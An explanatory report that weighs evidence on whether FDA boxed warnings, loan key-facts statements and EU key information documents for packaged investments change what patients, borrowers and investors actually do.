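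The warning came in March 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people away from doctors and could have cut new prescriptions anyway. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore compared montelukast with other asthma medicines that patients don't inhale and that had no new warning. Use of those kept rising, and montelukast's trend fell by 0.9 per 1,000 a month relative to theirs. The comparison is imperfect because few people take those medicines, and most who do are on newer drugs for severe asthma whose use was growing anyway. It also covers existing use, whereas the sudden fall was in new use. Stronger evidence for the warning's effect is that new use stayed low until the end of 2022, long after the first disruption. The warning probably reduced new prescriptions, but the size of the immediate drop is less certain than it appears from the statistics.

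The study didn't measure whether patients fared better. Research on whether montelukast causes psychiatric symptoms is mixed, so the fall in use may have spared some people harm or deprived them of a useful drug.

### The box or the news?

Among patients in the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for military veterans, most of the decline in use of varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, happened before the drug had a boxed warning. This raises doubt about how much of the effect comes from the box itself. The FDA issued a first safety communication about suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour in November 2007, a public health advisory in February 2008, and a boxed warning in July 2009. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) found that the number of users per quarter fell 69% in the year after the advisory, from 32,581 to 10,182. In the year after the boxed warning,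 it fell another 19%, from 10,980 to 8,946.

The advisory can't explain all of the drop in VHA prescriptions either. Newspapers ran critical stories, Congress held a hearing on why the VHA was still giving veterans the drug, and the VHA began requiring doctors to assess suicide risk before prescribing it. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, where the VHA's rules didn't apply, prescriptions fell less, by 38%.

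A large trial published in 2016 found no significant increase in psychiatric effects with varenicline compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo. The FDA removed the box that December, and use in the VHA recovered to 18,909 patients a quarter by the end of 2018. Desai and colleagues estimate that if use had stayed at its 2008 level, 411,712 more veterans would have taken the drug by the end of 2016 and 20,544 more would have quit smoking. They estimate that the lower use may have led to 454 deaths.

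They concede that the death figure might look speculative, since it combines quit rates and death rates from other groups of patients. The number of untreated veterans also seems too high, because it appears to add up quarterly counts, so the same person can be counted more than once. The direction of the estimate is easier to believe than its size, because varenicline works better than nicotine replacement, and use of nicotine replacement rose by a third as varenicline use collapsed.

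Bupropion, another drug for quitting smoking, got a box for similar psychiatric risks on the same day as varenicline, but research that Shanmugam and colleagues cite found that boxed warnings made no measurable difference to how often doctors prescribed bupropion. One possible reason is that bupropion is also an antidepressant. Antidepressants had carried a box about suicidal behaviour since 2005, so doctors may have learned little from a new one.

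Prescribing of fluoroquinolone antibiotics followed a similar pattern, falling after warnings about effects on the nervous system but not after a later warning about tears in the aorta. Doctors may have become habituated to the warnings, or those still prescribing these antibiotics may have already decided that the benefits justified the risks.

### Did the antidepressant warnings cost lives?

The most serious charge against any boxed warning is that the one on antidepressants, which warns of suicidal behaviour, led to suicides. In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. A boxed warning followed in January 2005, and in May 2007 the agency extended it to adults up to age 24.

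The evidence came from randomized trials. In trials with children and adolescents, suicidal thinking or behaviour was about twice as common on the drugs as on a placebo. A later analysis of 372 adult trials found higher odds of a suicide attempt among people under 25, no net effect between 25 and 64, and a protective effect in older people. Both results appear in a 2026 article in the policy magazine *Regulation* that defends the warning. Two of the three people who wrote it also worked on the adult analysis.

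With its antidepressant warnings, the FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, the kind of advice that Dusetzina found had the least effect. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and relied on the 11 whose designs met its criteria for reducing bias. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring, and it found no increase. Several found that young people got less care. According to The Hospitalist, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40%. *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?*, a news report on the review, says that seven studies found declines of 20 to 50% in antidepressant treatment and use. Suicide deaths then rose, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

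Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* reports that between 2005 and 2017, annual suicides per 100,000 people rose from 4.4 to 7.2 among adolescents and from 12.4 to 17.0 among young adults. In the Cato Institute's *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026), Khan, Arora and Prasad calculated from such increases that there were 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults.

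The proposed mechanism, that warnings frighten patients into refusing treatment and make doctors wary of offering it, is plausible. *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues, 2019) describes two Italian patients in their early twenties who refused an antidepressant, or gave it up within days, after reading about the suicide risk. Both later attempted suicide, survived, and recovered once they took the medication. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a warning written mainly for doctors can reach patients through websites and forums, with no one there to put the risk in proportion.

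The biggest difficulty for the claim that fewer prescriptions caused more suicides is timing. If the claim were true, suicides should have risen while prescribing was low. But the defenders in *Regulation* point out that between early 2005 and the end of 2007, when prescribing to young people fell by about 20%, suicide rates also fell, by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19 and 13% among boys of that age. Prescribing was back at its 2004 level by 2011. The steep rise in girls' suicides began around 2013, when more young people were taking antidepressants than before the warnings. Much of the increase in the Psychiatric News figures therefore came after prescribing had recovered.

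Later trends also fit the theory poorly. Prescribing rose similarly for boys and girls, yet by 2024 the suicide rate for boys was about 30% below its peak, while the rate for girls aged 10 to 14 was still climbing. European labels are stricter than the FDA's and state that doctors should not use antidepressants to treat depression in under-18s, yet the suicide rate among Europeans aged 15 to 19 fell between 2011 and 2022.

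It isn't certain that the warning caused the fall in prescribing. In 2005, prescriptions dropped in every age group up to 54. This could be spillover to patients the warning didn't cover, which Dusetzina's review makes plausible. Defenders of the warning instead attribute the drop to reduced marketing. Several popular brands were losing patent protection, and drug makers cut their spending on promotion by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. Both explanations fit the figures, and both may be partly right.

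The warning's defenders have a reputation at stake, and they acknowledge that their national statistics can't prove cause any better than the other side's. Falling suicide rates from 2005 to 2007 don't show that the warning was harmless, because the rates might have fallen further without it. The defenders also object that an influential early study blamed the boxed warning for a rise in adolescent suicides in 2004, before the warning existed. That rise did come after the 2003 advisory, but by the defenders' account prescribing didn't drop until 2005.

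*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), an earlier defence of the warning, had the same limits. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning, praised the paper in a commentary with Eric Storch, but they noted that the data behind its conclusions were mostly correlational (Goodman and Storch, 2020).

The objections weaken the claim about deaths more than the claim about care. It seems fairly safe to say that treatment declined for several years and that the closer monitoring the FDA wanted didn't happen, although only one good study measured monitoring. Not prescribing is easier for a doctor than arranging extra appointments. It remains unresolved whether young people died as a result, and the estimate of nearly 6,000 deaths goes far beyond the evidence.

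### Insurers as readers

Anaemia drugs for cancer patients are a rare case in which researchers tracked both prescribing and health. In March 2007 the FDA added a boxed warning about blood clots and early death to epoetin and darbepoetin. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, studied veterans on chemotherapy. Use of both drugs was already falling. Around the time of the warning it fell by an extra 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin, but clots and deaths didn't decline.

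The study could hardly have detected a benefit. In earlier trials, 7.5% of patients on these drugs had clots, compared with 4.9% of patients not on them. If 4.3 in every 100 patients no longer got epoetin, the expected result is about one fewer clot per 1,000 patients, in a group where more than a quarter died.

Outside the veterans' system, financial incentives reinforced the same warning, because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, changed its coverage and payment rules for these drugs immediately afterwards. An insurer needs to read a warning only once to turn it into a rule, either by dropping the drug from its formulary (the list of drugs it covers) or by requiring prior authorization, which means the doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay.

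Insurers have responded inconsistently to boxed warnings. *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes* (Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2017) examined how Medicare drug plans responded to ten new boxed warnings between 2007 and 2013, covering nine drugs that all had a safer alternative. Two years later, coverage had tightened after five of the warnings, loosened after one and stayed about the same after four. In most cases, the majority of plans still covered the drug without restrictions. The table gives some examples.

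| Drug and year of warning | Plans covering it without restrictions before | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone (diabetes), 2007 | 78% | No significant change |
| Rosiglitazone, 2011 | 57% | 32% |
| Pioglitazone (diabetes), 2007 | 67% | 73% |
| Varenicline (smoking), 2009 | 60% | 51% |
| Propylthiouracil (overactive thyroid), 2010 | 100% | No significant change |
| Dronedarone (irregular heartbeat), 2011 | 82% | 72%, then back to 80% after two years |
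| Ketoconazole (fungal infections), 2013 | 100% | 84% |

The propylthiouracil result is the most surprising in the table. The FDA had clearly said that only patients who couldn't tolerate the main alternative should take the drug, but the plans kept covering it for everyone. Varenicline shows the opposite danger, that an intermediary acting on warnings will also act on mistaken ones. The share of plans that covered it with restrictions rose from 21% to 49%, mostly because they began to require prior authorization, and seven years later the FDA withdrew the warning. Dhruva and colleagues looked only at coverage rules, so their study can't show whether the restrictions changed what patients took.

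### Taking the warning away

The FDA is now removing most of the boxed text from hormone therapy for menopause, which offers a chance to see what happens when a warning is taken away. In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took estrogen, alone or with a second hormone. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a very large trial, linked hormone pills to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer, and the FDA then added a boxed warning to all estrogen drugs.

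*Hormone Therapy Use Nearly Doubled Since 2017* (Bartelt, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures showing that hormone therapy use among women past menopause fell from roughly 27% in 1999 to under 5% by 2020. Prescriptions dropped for women of all ages, including those in early menopause, although later analysis found no increased risk of heart problems for women in their fifties. This looks like spillover again, but prescriptions fell sharply after the trial results came out, so the headlines may well have reduced use more than the boxed warning did.

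In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning on menopausal hormone products. By February 2026 it had received proposals from 29 companies, and that month it approved new labels for the first six products. Three estrogen patches followed on October 30, bringing the total to nine (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026). Estrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining, according to The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin.

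Supporters of the change said the old warning scared away women who could benefit. Other experts objected that the FDA had skipped its usual public meeting of independent advisers. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI, 2025) took no position on the box but noted that no later trial of similar size had changed the overall balance of risks and benefits for the pills.

The warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain in the prescribing information, only lower down. If prescribing rises because of that move, the box itself must have been putting people off, apart from the information in it. Defenders of the antidepressant warning assert that no published evidence shows a warning carries less weight outside a box, and such a rise would be evidence that it does. But the effect of the move will be hard to isolate, because the FDA also added data on women in their fifties and a recommendation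 to consider starting treatment before 60, and it announced all this with a good deal of publicity.

Prescribing has risen since the announcement, but it was already rising steeply. In the records of 163 million women, Bartelt and colleagues found that use held at just under 2% until the end of 2022, then climbed to 3.6% by April 2026. Truveta's *Estrogen-based hormone replacement therapy use is rising* (2026), based on another large set of health records, reports that estrogen prescribing rose 19%, from 19.7 to 23.5 per 1,000 women, between July 2025 and February 2026. More than half of that period came before the announcement.

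Hormone therapy prescriptions at the Johns Hopkins health system rose from 35 to 50 per 1,000 patients during 2025 and reached 61 in early 2026 (Sarnak, 2026, *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause, hormone therapy*). The latest increase is larger than the average quarterly rise during 2025, as one would expect if the announcement increased prescribing. But it is one data point from one health system, and Sarnak said the data ended too soon to assess the change fully. She and her colleague Wen Shen attribute the longer rise to growing attention to women's health and to media coverage of menopause.

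Supply problems also make the effect of the label changes harder to judge. The US health department said demand for estrogen patches grew after the February changes and that manufacturers were making twice as many as a year earlier. But CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action* (2026) described women struggling to get them, so pharmacy data may understate how many want treatment. A better test would compare the nine products that have new labels with similar products whose new labels are still awaiting approval. If use of the nine grew faster and they were no easier to get, that would be fairly good evidence that the box mattered.

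## Do loan key-facts statements help borrowers choose cheaper credit?

A key-facts statement is a short summary of a loan's cost and conditions that a lender gives a borrower. Its main purpose, unlike that of a boxed warning, is to help people compare rival products. In a laboratory experiment, a good statement made people much more likely to pick the cheapest loan. Among real borrowers, the effects have been smaller and less consistent. Some people borrowed less or missed fewer payments, but there is little evidence that many borrowers moved to cheaper loans.

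### What the form contains

India's form is a useful example because the central bank prescribes every field. It appears in the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) circular *Key Facts Statement (KFS) for Loans & Advances* (2024).

| Field | What the lender fills in |
|---|---|
| Loan | Type, reference number, approved amount, length, and whether the money comes at once or in stages |
| Instalments | Number, amount and starting date |
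| Interest | The rate, and whether it is fixed, floating or a mix |
| Floating rates | The benchmark, the lender's margin, how often the rate resets, and what a change of 0.25 points would do to the instalments |
| Fees | Processing, insurance, valuation and other charges, with the lender's own fees separate from those it passes on |
| Annual percentage rate | One yearly figure that combines interest and fees |
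| Possible charges | Penalties for late payment, and the cost of repaying early or switching between floating and fixed rates |
| Other terms | Clauses on debt collectors and complaints, a contact for complaints, whether the lender may transfer the loan, and any cooling-off period for a digital loan |

The lender must also attach a repayment schedule, explain the form in a language the borrower understands, and get the borrower to acknowledge that they understood it. The terms bind the lender for at least three working days, or one day for loans of less than a week. The lender can't later charge a fee that isn't on the form without the borrower's explicit consent, which protects even borrowers who never read the form.

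The most important field is the annual percentage rate (APR). An ordinary interest rate leaves out fees. The APR is the yearly rate at which all the repayments, with later ones counting for less, are worth exactly what the borrower received. In the RBI's example, someone borrows 20,000 rupees for two years at 15% and pays 400 rupees in fees, which leaves 19,600. The monthly instalment is 969.73 rupees, so the APR is the rate that solves

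19,600 = 969.73/(1 + APR/12) + 969.73/(1 + APR/12)² + … + 969.73/(1 + APR/12)²⁴

The answer is 17.07%. Now suppose that a second lender, invented for this comparison, offers the same 20,000 rupees at 16% with no fees.

| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 15% | 16% |
| Fees | 400 rupees | None |
| Monthly instalment | 970 rupees | 979 rupees |
| Interest and fees over two years | 3,674 rupees | 3,502 rupees |
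| APR | 17.07% | 16% |

Loan A has the lower interest rate and the lower instalment, yet it costs 172 rupees more. The APR ranks the two correctly.

The APR can still mislead borrowers, because the calculation assumes that they keep the loan for the full two years. Loan A has a lower APR than a third loan, which charges 18% interest and no fees. But loan A would cost more for someone who repaid after six months without a penalty, because its 400-rupee fee doesn't shrink when the loan ends early. That borrower would pay 1,763 rupees in interest and fees on loan A and about 1,640 on the third loan.

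### Where the law requires it

The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968 standardized how lenders calculate and state the price of credit, and lenders have had to disclose the APR ever since. A 2009 law required credit card statements to show how long it would take to clear the debt by paying only the minimum. A 2015 rule introduced the Loan Estimate for mortgages and, as Nicoletti and Zhu note in *Economic Consequences of Transparency Regulation* (2023), simplified the earlier disclosures.

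Peru introduced a similar law in 2005 and Mexico in 2009. Giné, Martínez Cuellar and Mazer explain in *Information Disclosure and Demand Elasticity of Financial Products* (2017) that most countries prescribe what lenders must disclose but let them design the format. Ghana is an exception, with a compulsory form for loans.

India had separate key-facts rules for banks, microfinance and digital lending until the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) merged them in April 2024. The single form became compulsory for new fixed-term loans to individuals and smaller businesses on October 1, 2024, but credit cards are exempt. The RBI has since reorganized its rulebook and issued consolidated conduct rules for commercial banks on November 28, 2025, according to TaxGuru's *RBI (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Directions, 2025*. The RBI's draft of the equivalent rules for non-bank lenders, *Reserve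 Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Responsible Business Conduct) Directions, 2025*, included the key-facts statement as an annex. SCC Online's *RBI's Comprehensive Framework of 244 Directions* (2025) lists those rules as finalized.

### Choosing a loan in a laboratory

Giné and colleagues tested a standardized statement on about 1,700 people from around the capitals of Mexico and Peru, mostly on low to middle incomes. The loan results come from 778 of them, since the others chose among savings accounts. Each loan participant received a borrower profile, such as someone who makes every payment on time, and had ten minutes to pick the three best loans, usually from five. Participants earned more for correct answers. Everyone repeated the task with several formats in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's choices across formats.

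People picked the cheapest loan 42% of the time using lenders' own brochures and 65% of the time using a standardized statement that the researchers had designed with the national regulator. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers added the APR and fees to any brochure that lacked them, so the experiment mostly tested layout. It may therefore understate the statement's advantage over real brochures, which typically left out some of this information.

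In Peru, the experiment also included key-facts statements that lenders had designed themselves. The regulator prescribed their minimum content but not their layout, so the APR might be in the top left corner of one lender's statement and the tenth row of another's. These statements did no better than brochures. This is probably the study's most useful finding about fixed formats, since it suggests that prescribing the facts achieves little if each lender can decide where to put them.

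In Mexico, comparison tables of five loans worked about as well as the standardized statement. A table of ten loans did no better than brochures, which the researchers attribute to too much choice. But finding the best of ten loans is harder than finding the best of five, so the longer table may have helped more than this result suggests. Showing the total cost in pesos instead of as a percentage raised the share of correct choices by 8 percentage points. Text messages and phone calls with advice before the session made no difference, and neither did a glossary.

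The researchers also calculated price elasticity, here the percentage change in the chance that people rank a loan first when its cost rises by 1%. It was −1.04 with brochures and −3.19 with the standardized statement. If 200 people would choose a certain loan and its cost then rose by 5%, the lender would lose about 10 of them with brochures and about 32 with the standardized statement. If real borrowers behaved like this, the statement would give lenders a much stronger reason to compete on price.

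People who couldn't answer a simple question about interest gained the most from the standardized statement. Financial literacy raised price elasticity by 58% with brochures but by only 7% with the statement. For savings accounts, correct choices rose only from 32% to 34%. The Mexican version of the savings form left out the total return, the figure people needed.

### What real borrowers did

Everyone in the laboratory had to choose a loan, whereas *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) studied people who already had a credit card. The sample was 167,190 cards from the riskiest third of a large Mexican bank's customers. In February 2011 the bank sent seven different messages to random groups. One message, sent to 12,900 customers, gave the customer's own interest rate in very large type. The average rate was 44% a year, and only 3% of customers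 in a survey claimed to know their exact rate. The average customer could probably have saved about 1,800 pesos a year at the cheapest of Mexico's five largest banks.

The interest-rate message had no detectable effect overall. Average debt the following month was 35 pesos lower than in the comparison group, out of about 17,400. That difference could easily be due to chance. Customers were also no more likely to close their accounts or fall behind on payments. But debt fell by 525 pesos, or 3%, among customers who had a card at another bank, perhaps because they could move their debt there.

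Another message told customers how many months it would take to clear their debt if they paid only the minimum. The true average was 27 months, but customers guessed 13. The message didn't reduce their debt, and it led to more missed payments among those with high debts, possibly because it discouraged them. Messages that included a judgement, as an interpretive label might, worked slightly better. A thermometer picture showing customers that they were at high risk of default reduced late payment by about 8%, and a warning about overconfidence cut debt by 0.7%. These effects lasted only a month or two.

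*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2010) found a clearer response among payday borrowers, who take out small loans that fall due on their next payday. At 77 US stores of one chain, staff handed over the cash in envelopes, and the researchers changed the information printed on them from day to day. One version showed that the fees for repeatedly renewing a $300 loan reach $45 after two weeks and $270 after three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. Over roughly the next four months, borrowers in the comparison group took a loan in 54% of pay periods. The envelope with the dollar figures lowered that share by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%.

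An envelope that compared APRs, 443% for a payday loan and 16% for a credit card, had a smaller effect on whether people borrowed, and the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main analysis. One reason may be that borrowers misread the APR. In a small phone survey, about half said they didn't know the typical APR on a payday loan. Many of the others gave a figure close to the fee, as if $17 per $100 borrowed for two weeks were 17% a year. The APR doesn't help borrowers who misunderstand it, even though it may be the best single number for ranking loans.

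The payday experiment is evidence that disclosure reduces borrowing, but not that it leads people to cheaper credit. Many of these customers couldn't get a credit card. Only 1,441 of the 6,538 borrowers the researchers approached agreed to take part. The records covered a single lender, although the dollar envelope had a similar effect in areas with few or no competing stores. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a blog post that praises the experiment, points out that it holds lenders' behaviour constant. If every payday lender had to print such figures, some might change their fees or sales methods.

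*Removing the Fine Print* (Kulkarni, Truffa and Iberti, 2020) examines rules in force in Chile, using official records of roughly six million consumer loans. From October 2011, banks had to offer a standardized contract to anyone who wanted to borrow less than about $40,000 for less than three years. The contract left out the extra insurance that banks often added automatically, and it showed the APR, the monthly payment, the total cost and each fee. For loans above the dollar cut-off, banks didn't have to offer the contract or make these disclosures. At the end of July 2012, a second law extended the disclosures to all consumer loans, but banks still didn't have to offer the standardized contract above the cut-off.

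The law set the cut-off in an inflation-linked unit, but people borrow in pesos, so the same loan could fall on either side as the exchange rate between the two changed. This makes it less likely that borrowers or banks chose their side deliberately. While only the first law applied, about 34% of borrowers just above the cut-off ever missed a payment, and the rate just below it was 14.4 percentage points lower. After the second law, the researchers found no significant difference, so they attribute the earlier improvement to disclosure. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the effects of disclosure and standardization simply add together. It would also fail if the second law led banks to drop the extra insurance from larger loans.

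The cut-off comparison used only 1,088 of the millions of loans, all far larger than the average loan of 3,400 dollars. About 10% of them (110 loans) ever had a missed payment. This is hard to reconcile with a rate of 34% just above the cut-off, so the size of the effect deserves some caution. Interest rates didn't differ across the cut-off, so the borrowers seem to have coped better with repayments without getting cheaper loans.

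To study smaller loans, the researchers compared neighbourhoods by average education, which is weaker evidence because neighbourhoods differ in many other ways. In the least educated areas, missed payments fell by about 10 percentage points after the standardized contract was introduced, relative to areas with average education, while the disclosure law seems to have made little difference. The most educated areas showed the opposite pattern. In a summary for the World Bank's *Removing the fine print*, the researchers report that more educated borrowers lowered their interest rates by 2 percentage points after the first law and by twice as much after the second, while rates for less educated borrowers became more spread out. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can lead to cheaper credit, but the lower rates went to the more educated borrowers, who needed the least help.

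An older American case is more encouraging. In 1981 the US government relaxed enforcement of truth-in-lending rules for finance companies relative to banks. Seira and colleagues, summarizing research by Stango and Zinman, report that the rules did not affect average interest rates, but that once enforcement weakened, people who tend to underestimate APRs were more likely to pay higher rates at finance companies than at banks. Enforced disclosure had apparently protected some of the borrowers who were easiest to mislead.

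### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

The laboratory participants saw the statement while they were choosing, but the Mexican cardholders got their message by post long after choosing a card. Payday borrowers also got the envelope too late for that day's loan, but most of them had to decide within weeks whether to borrow again, which may be why the envelope worked better than the Mexican message. Some mandates have also required disclosure too late. When Giné and colleagues ran their experiment, lenders in Peru had to provide the key-facts statement after the customer had signed up. Even where the rules require it sooner, sales staff may hold it back.

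Another difference is that the laboratory participants could compare several loans. A borrower who sees a single interest rate may not know whether it is high. But showing borrowers the alternatives isn't enough either. Seira and colleagues also report an experiment at two other Mexican banks, with about 30,000 customers in each group. One group received a table of rival cards' prices once, and another received it every month for seven months. Neither group's debt or late payments changed detectably.

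Perhaps the biggest difference is that many real borrowers don't shop around. In Peru, fewer than a third of the laboratory participants had compared more than one product the last time they took out a loan or opened a savings account. Giné and colleagues cite a study in which savers with low-paying accounts received details of better ones and a simple form for switching. About 90% did nothing and didn't remember getting the information.

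Disclosure also adds little when people can already find the price. In an experiment described by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, a Brazilian credit card company offered 19,690 customers a way to pay off their balances in instalments. It varied the interest rate at random and displayed it either prominently or in a footnote. Customers responded to the rate even when it was in a footnote, and making it prominent had only small effects.

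Shopping for a loan takes effort and some skill, which may explain why the studies disagree about who benefits. In the laboratory, the researchers had already collected the alternatives, and people with little financial knowledge gained the most. The payday envelope with dollar figures required no searching, and it had the least effect on college graduates. In Chile, borrowers who wanted a better rate had to find another lender or bargain, and the more educated did better. Financial pressure can matter too. Public Citizen's *Paper on how disclosure's effects vary by consumer income* found in an experiment that prominent fee disclosure often made decisions more accurate but increased stress among financially vulnerable people, who kept choosing immediate access to the money on a card even when fees took as much as 40% of its value.

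India's form partly solves the timing problem, because borrowers get it before they sign and usually have at least three working days to look for a better loan. But the form states an approved loan amount, so borrowers get it only after applying, and someone who wants to compare three lenders' forms has to apply to all three. Mexican regulators have tried to make comparison possible earlier. Giné and colleagues report that the regulators require lenders to supply product details in a machine-readable format, which comparison sites can use to show people rival loans before they apply.

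## Do Europe's key information documents help people choose investments?

A key information document (KID) is a summary of a packaged investment, at most three pages long. Since January 2018, providers have had to draw one up before selling such an investment to the public in the European Union. Packaged investments include funds, life insurance with an investment element, and structured products, whose payout follows a formula linked to something like a share index. People who buy company shares directly don't get a KID.

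In the largest test, about two thirds of people given a key information document (KID) picked the best product, though only a tenth understood the probabilities. There is very little evidence on whether KIDs change what people actually buy. For their first five years, KIDs included forecasts that could make an investment look safest just after its price had soared. The rules prescribed the formula for these forecasts, so even honest providers had to print them.

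### What the document contains

The EU created the key information document (KID) after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014), people had often invested without understanding the risks and costs, and the existing documents did little to help them compare products. Lawmakers also thought people might not use the information unless it was short. They therefore required every KID to use the same headings in the same order.

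| Heading | What the provider fills in |
|---|---|
| What is this product? | Its type, its aims and the investors it is meant for |
| What are the risks and what could I get in return? | A risk score from 1 to 7 and several performance scenarios |
| What happens if the provider is unable to pay out? | Whether a guarantee or compensation scheme would cover the loss |
| What are the costs? | Entry, exit and running costs, in money and as a yearly percentage |
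| How long should I hold it and can I take money out early? | The recommended holding period and any penalty for leaving sooner |
| How can I complain? | Contact details and procedure |
| Other relevant information | Anything else the law requires |

The provider is responsible for the document's accuracy. Investors who lose money by relying on a misleading KID can seek compensation.

A loan's annual percentage rate follows mostly from terms already in the contract, but a KID includes estimates about an uncertain future, which require a model. The EU chose the model in a set of technical rules, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/653.

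For the risk score, the provider of an ordinary fund starts with past returns, usually from the last five years. From these it estimates a loss so large that only 2.5% of outcomes would be worse, then works out how volatile a product with bell-shaped returns would have to be to produce that loss. (Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns.) Leaving out corrections for lopsided returns, the two steps are

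L = −1.96σ√T − σ²T/2

equivalent volatility = (√(3.842 − 2L) − 1.96)/√T

Here σ is the fund's past volatility, T is the recommended holding period in years, and L is the bad outcome, expressed as a logarithmic return. If σ is 10% and T is 5, L is −0.463, or a loss of about 37%. The second formula then converts L back to a volatility of 10%. Calculating L first matters for products with unusual payouts, because their ordinary volatility would understate how much they can lose.

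The equivalent volatility determines the market-risk score.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly volatility | Under 0.5% | 0.5 to 5% | 5 to 12% | 12 to 20% | 20 to 30% | 30 to 80% | 80% or more |

A separate grade measures the risk that whoever owes the money won't pay, and a poor grade can raise the final risk score. A structured product with a steady payout from a financially weak bank can therefore score as high as a share fund.

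The cost table shows total costs as an amount of money and as a reduction in the yearly return. If a product would earn 4% a year before costs and 2.5% after, the yearly impact is 1.5 percentage points.

### Forecasts that rose with the market

The original performance scenarios were the KID's central failure. For most funds, the provider took the average return of the past five years, assumed it would continue, and spread possible outcomes around it. The "moderate" scenario was the middle outcome. Only one outcome in ten would be worse than the "unfavourable" scenario, and only one in ten would be better than the "favourable" one. Without costs and the corrections for lopsided returns, the formula for an investment of 10,000 euros was

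final value = 10,000 × exp(mT − σ²T/2 + zσ√T)

The average past return per year is m, and z is −1.28, 0 or 1.28 for the three scenarios. The problem is m, because five years of returns are of very little use in predicting the average return over the next five, and m is highest just after a long rise in prices.

Consider two invented funds, each with a recommended holding period of five years. The cautious fund has returned an average of 3% a year with a volatility of 4%. The growth fund has had five excellent years, with an average return of 12% and a volatility of 10%. Then it loses 39% of its value in a year. Its five-year record now consists of four good years and the crash, which gives an average return of about −0.4% and, let's say, a volatility of 22%. (The averages are logarithmic returns, which can be added from year to year. The crash counts as −50% on that scale.)

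| | Risk score | Unfavourable | Moderate | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious fund | 2 | €10,320 | €11,572 | €12,976 |
| Growth fund after the boom | 3 | €13,348 | €17,771 | €23,660 |
| Growth fund after the crash | 5 | €4,627 | €8,685 | €16,302 |

Just before the crash, the growth fund's unfavourable scenario was a gain of a third, which was better than the cautious fund's favourable scenario. Someone comparing the two KIDs would have had little reason to choose the cautious fund. The original format also showed results for shorter periods, and the growth fund's unfavourable scenario for one year would have been a loss of 1.3%. A year later, after the fall, both the scenarios and the risk score looked much worse.

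Almost all of the false comfort comes from projecting past growth. With the growth term m set to zero, the growth fund's unfavourable outcome after the boom would be 7,326 euros instead of 13,348. The risk score's formula leaves out past growth, so a reader could see a middling risk score next to scenarios in which it was hard to lose money.

In September 2016 the European Parliament rejected the first version of the technical rules by 602 votes to 4, warning that even the adverse scenario could fail to show that investors might lose money. The Commission postponed the KID by a year and added a fourth scenario, for stressed markets, which assumed higher volatility and no growth. This gave readers at least one pessimistic figure. But the other three scenarios still used the average past return, and readers had to work out for themselves why the "unfavourable" and "stress" figures were so far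 apart.

Complaints began as soon as the format took effect. In January 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates investment firms in the United Kingdom, acknowledged concerns that the scenarios might look too optimistic for a minority of products, and allowed firms to supply an explanation alongside the KID. The Association of Investment Companies, a British trade body, titled its critique of the document *Burn Before Reading*. When the three EU financial supervisors proposed amendments, WatersTechnology's *Industry Lukewarm on ‘Quick Fixes’ to PRIIPs Rules* reported industry fears that the scenarios would remain misleading and expose providers to claims of mis-selling. The law prescribed how providers had to calculate the forecast, but also made them liable for misleading documents.

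Since January 2023, new rules have based the favourable and unfavourable scenarios for ordinary funds on the best and worst results over past periods as long as the recommended holding period. The moderate scenario is the median result. The record must go back at least ten years, and a provider can use a suitable benchmark if the fund is younger. This is a clear improvement, because one boom no longer sets all three figures, but the figures still depend on which years the record covers. A KID written in January 2023 for a fund with a five-year holding period would look back to about January 2013, so it would miss the 2008 crisis.

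### When the prescribed number is wrong

The original KID stopped sellers from choosing the most flattering figures, but its formula still produced flattering ones. This error was harder to avoid than a misleading brochure because it appeared across the market, and a careful provider couldn't simply replace the number with a better one.

The scenarios were most inflated for whatever had recently done best, so they distorted the ranking of products as well as the individual forecasts. If every forecast had been 20% too high, the ranking would have stayed the same.

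The other prescribed numbers had similar problems. Venture capital trusts are listed British funds that invest in small, young companies. Their shares trade rarely, which makes their prices look steady and can give them a low risk score. In 2022 the FCA required the trusts to show a score of at least 6 out of 7. It also replaced the numerical scenarios in British KIDs with written descriptions of what might affect performance.

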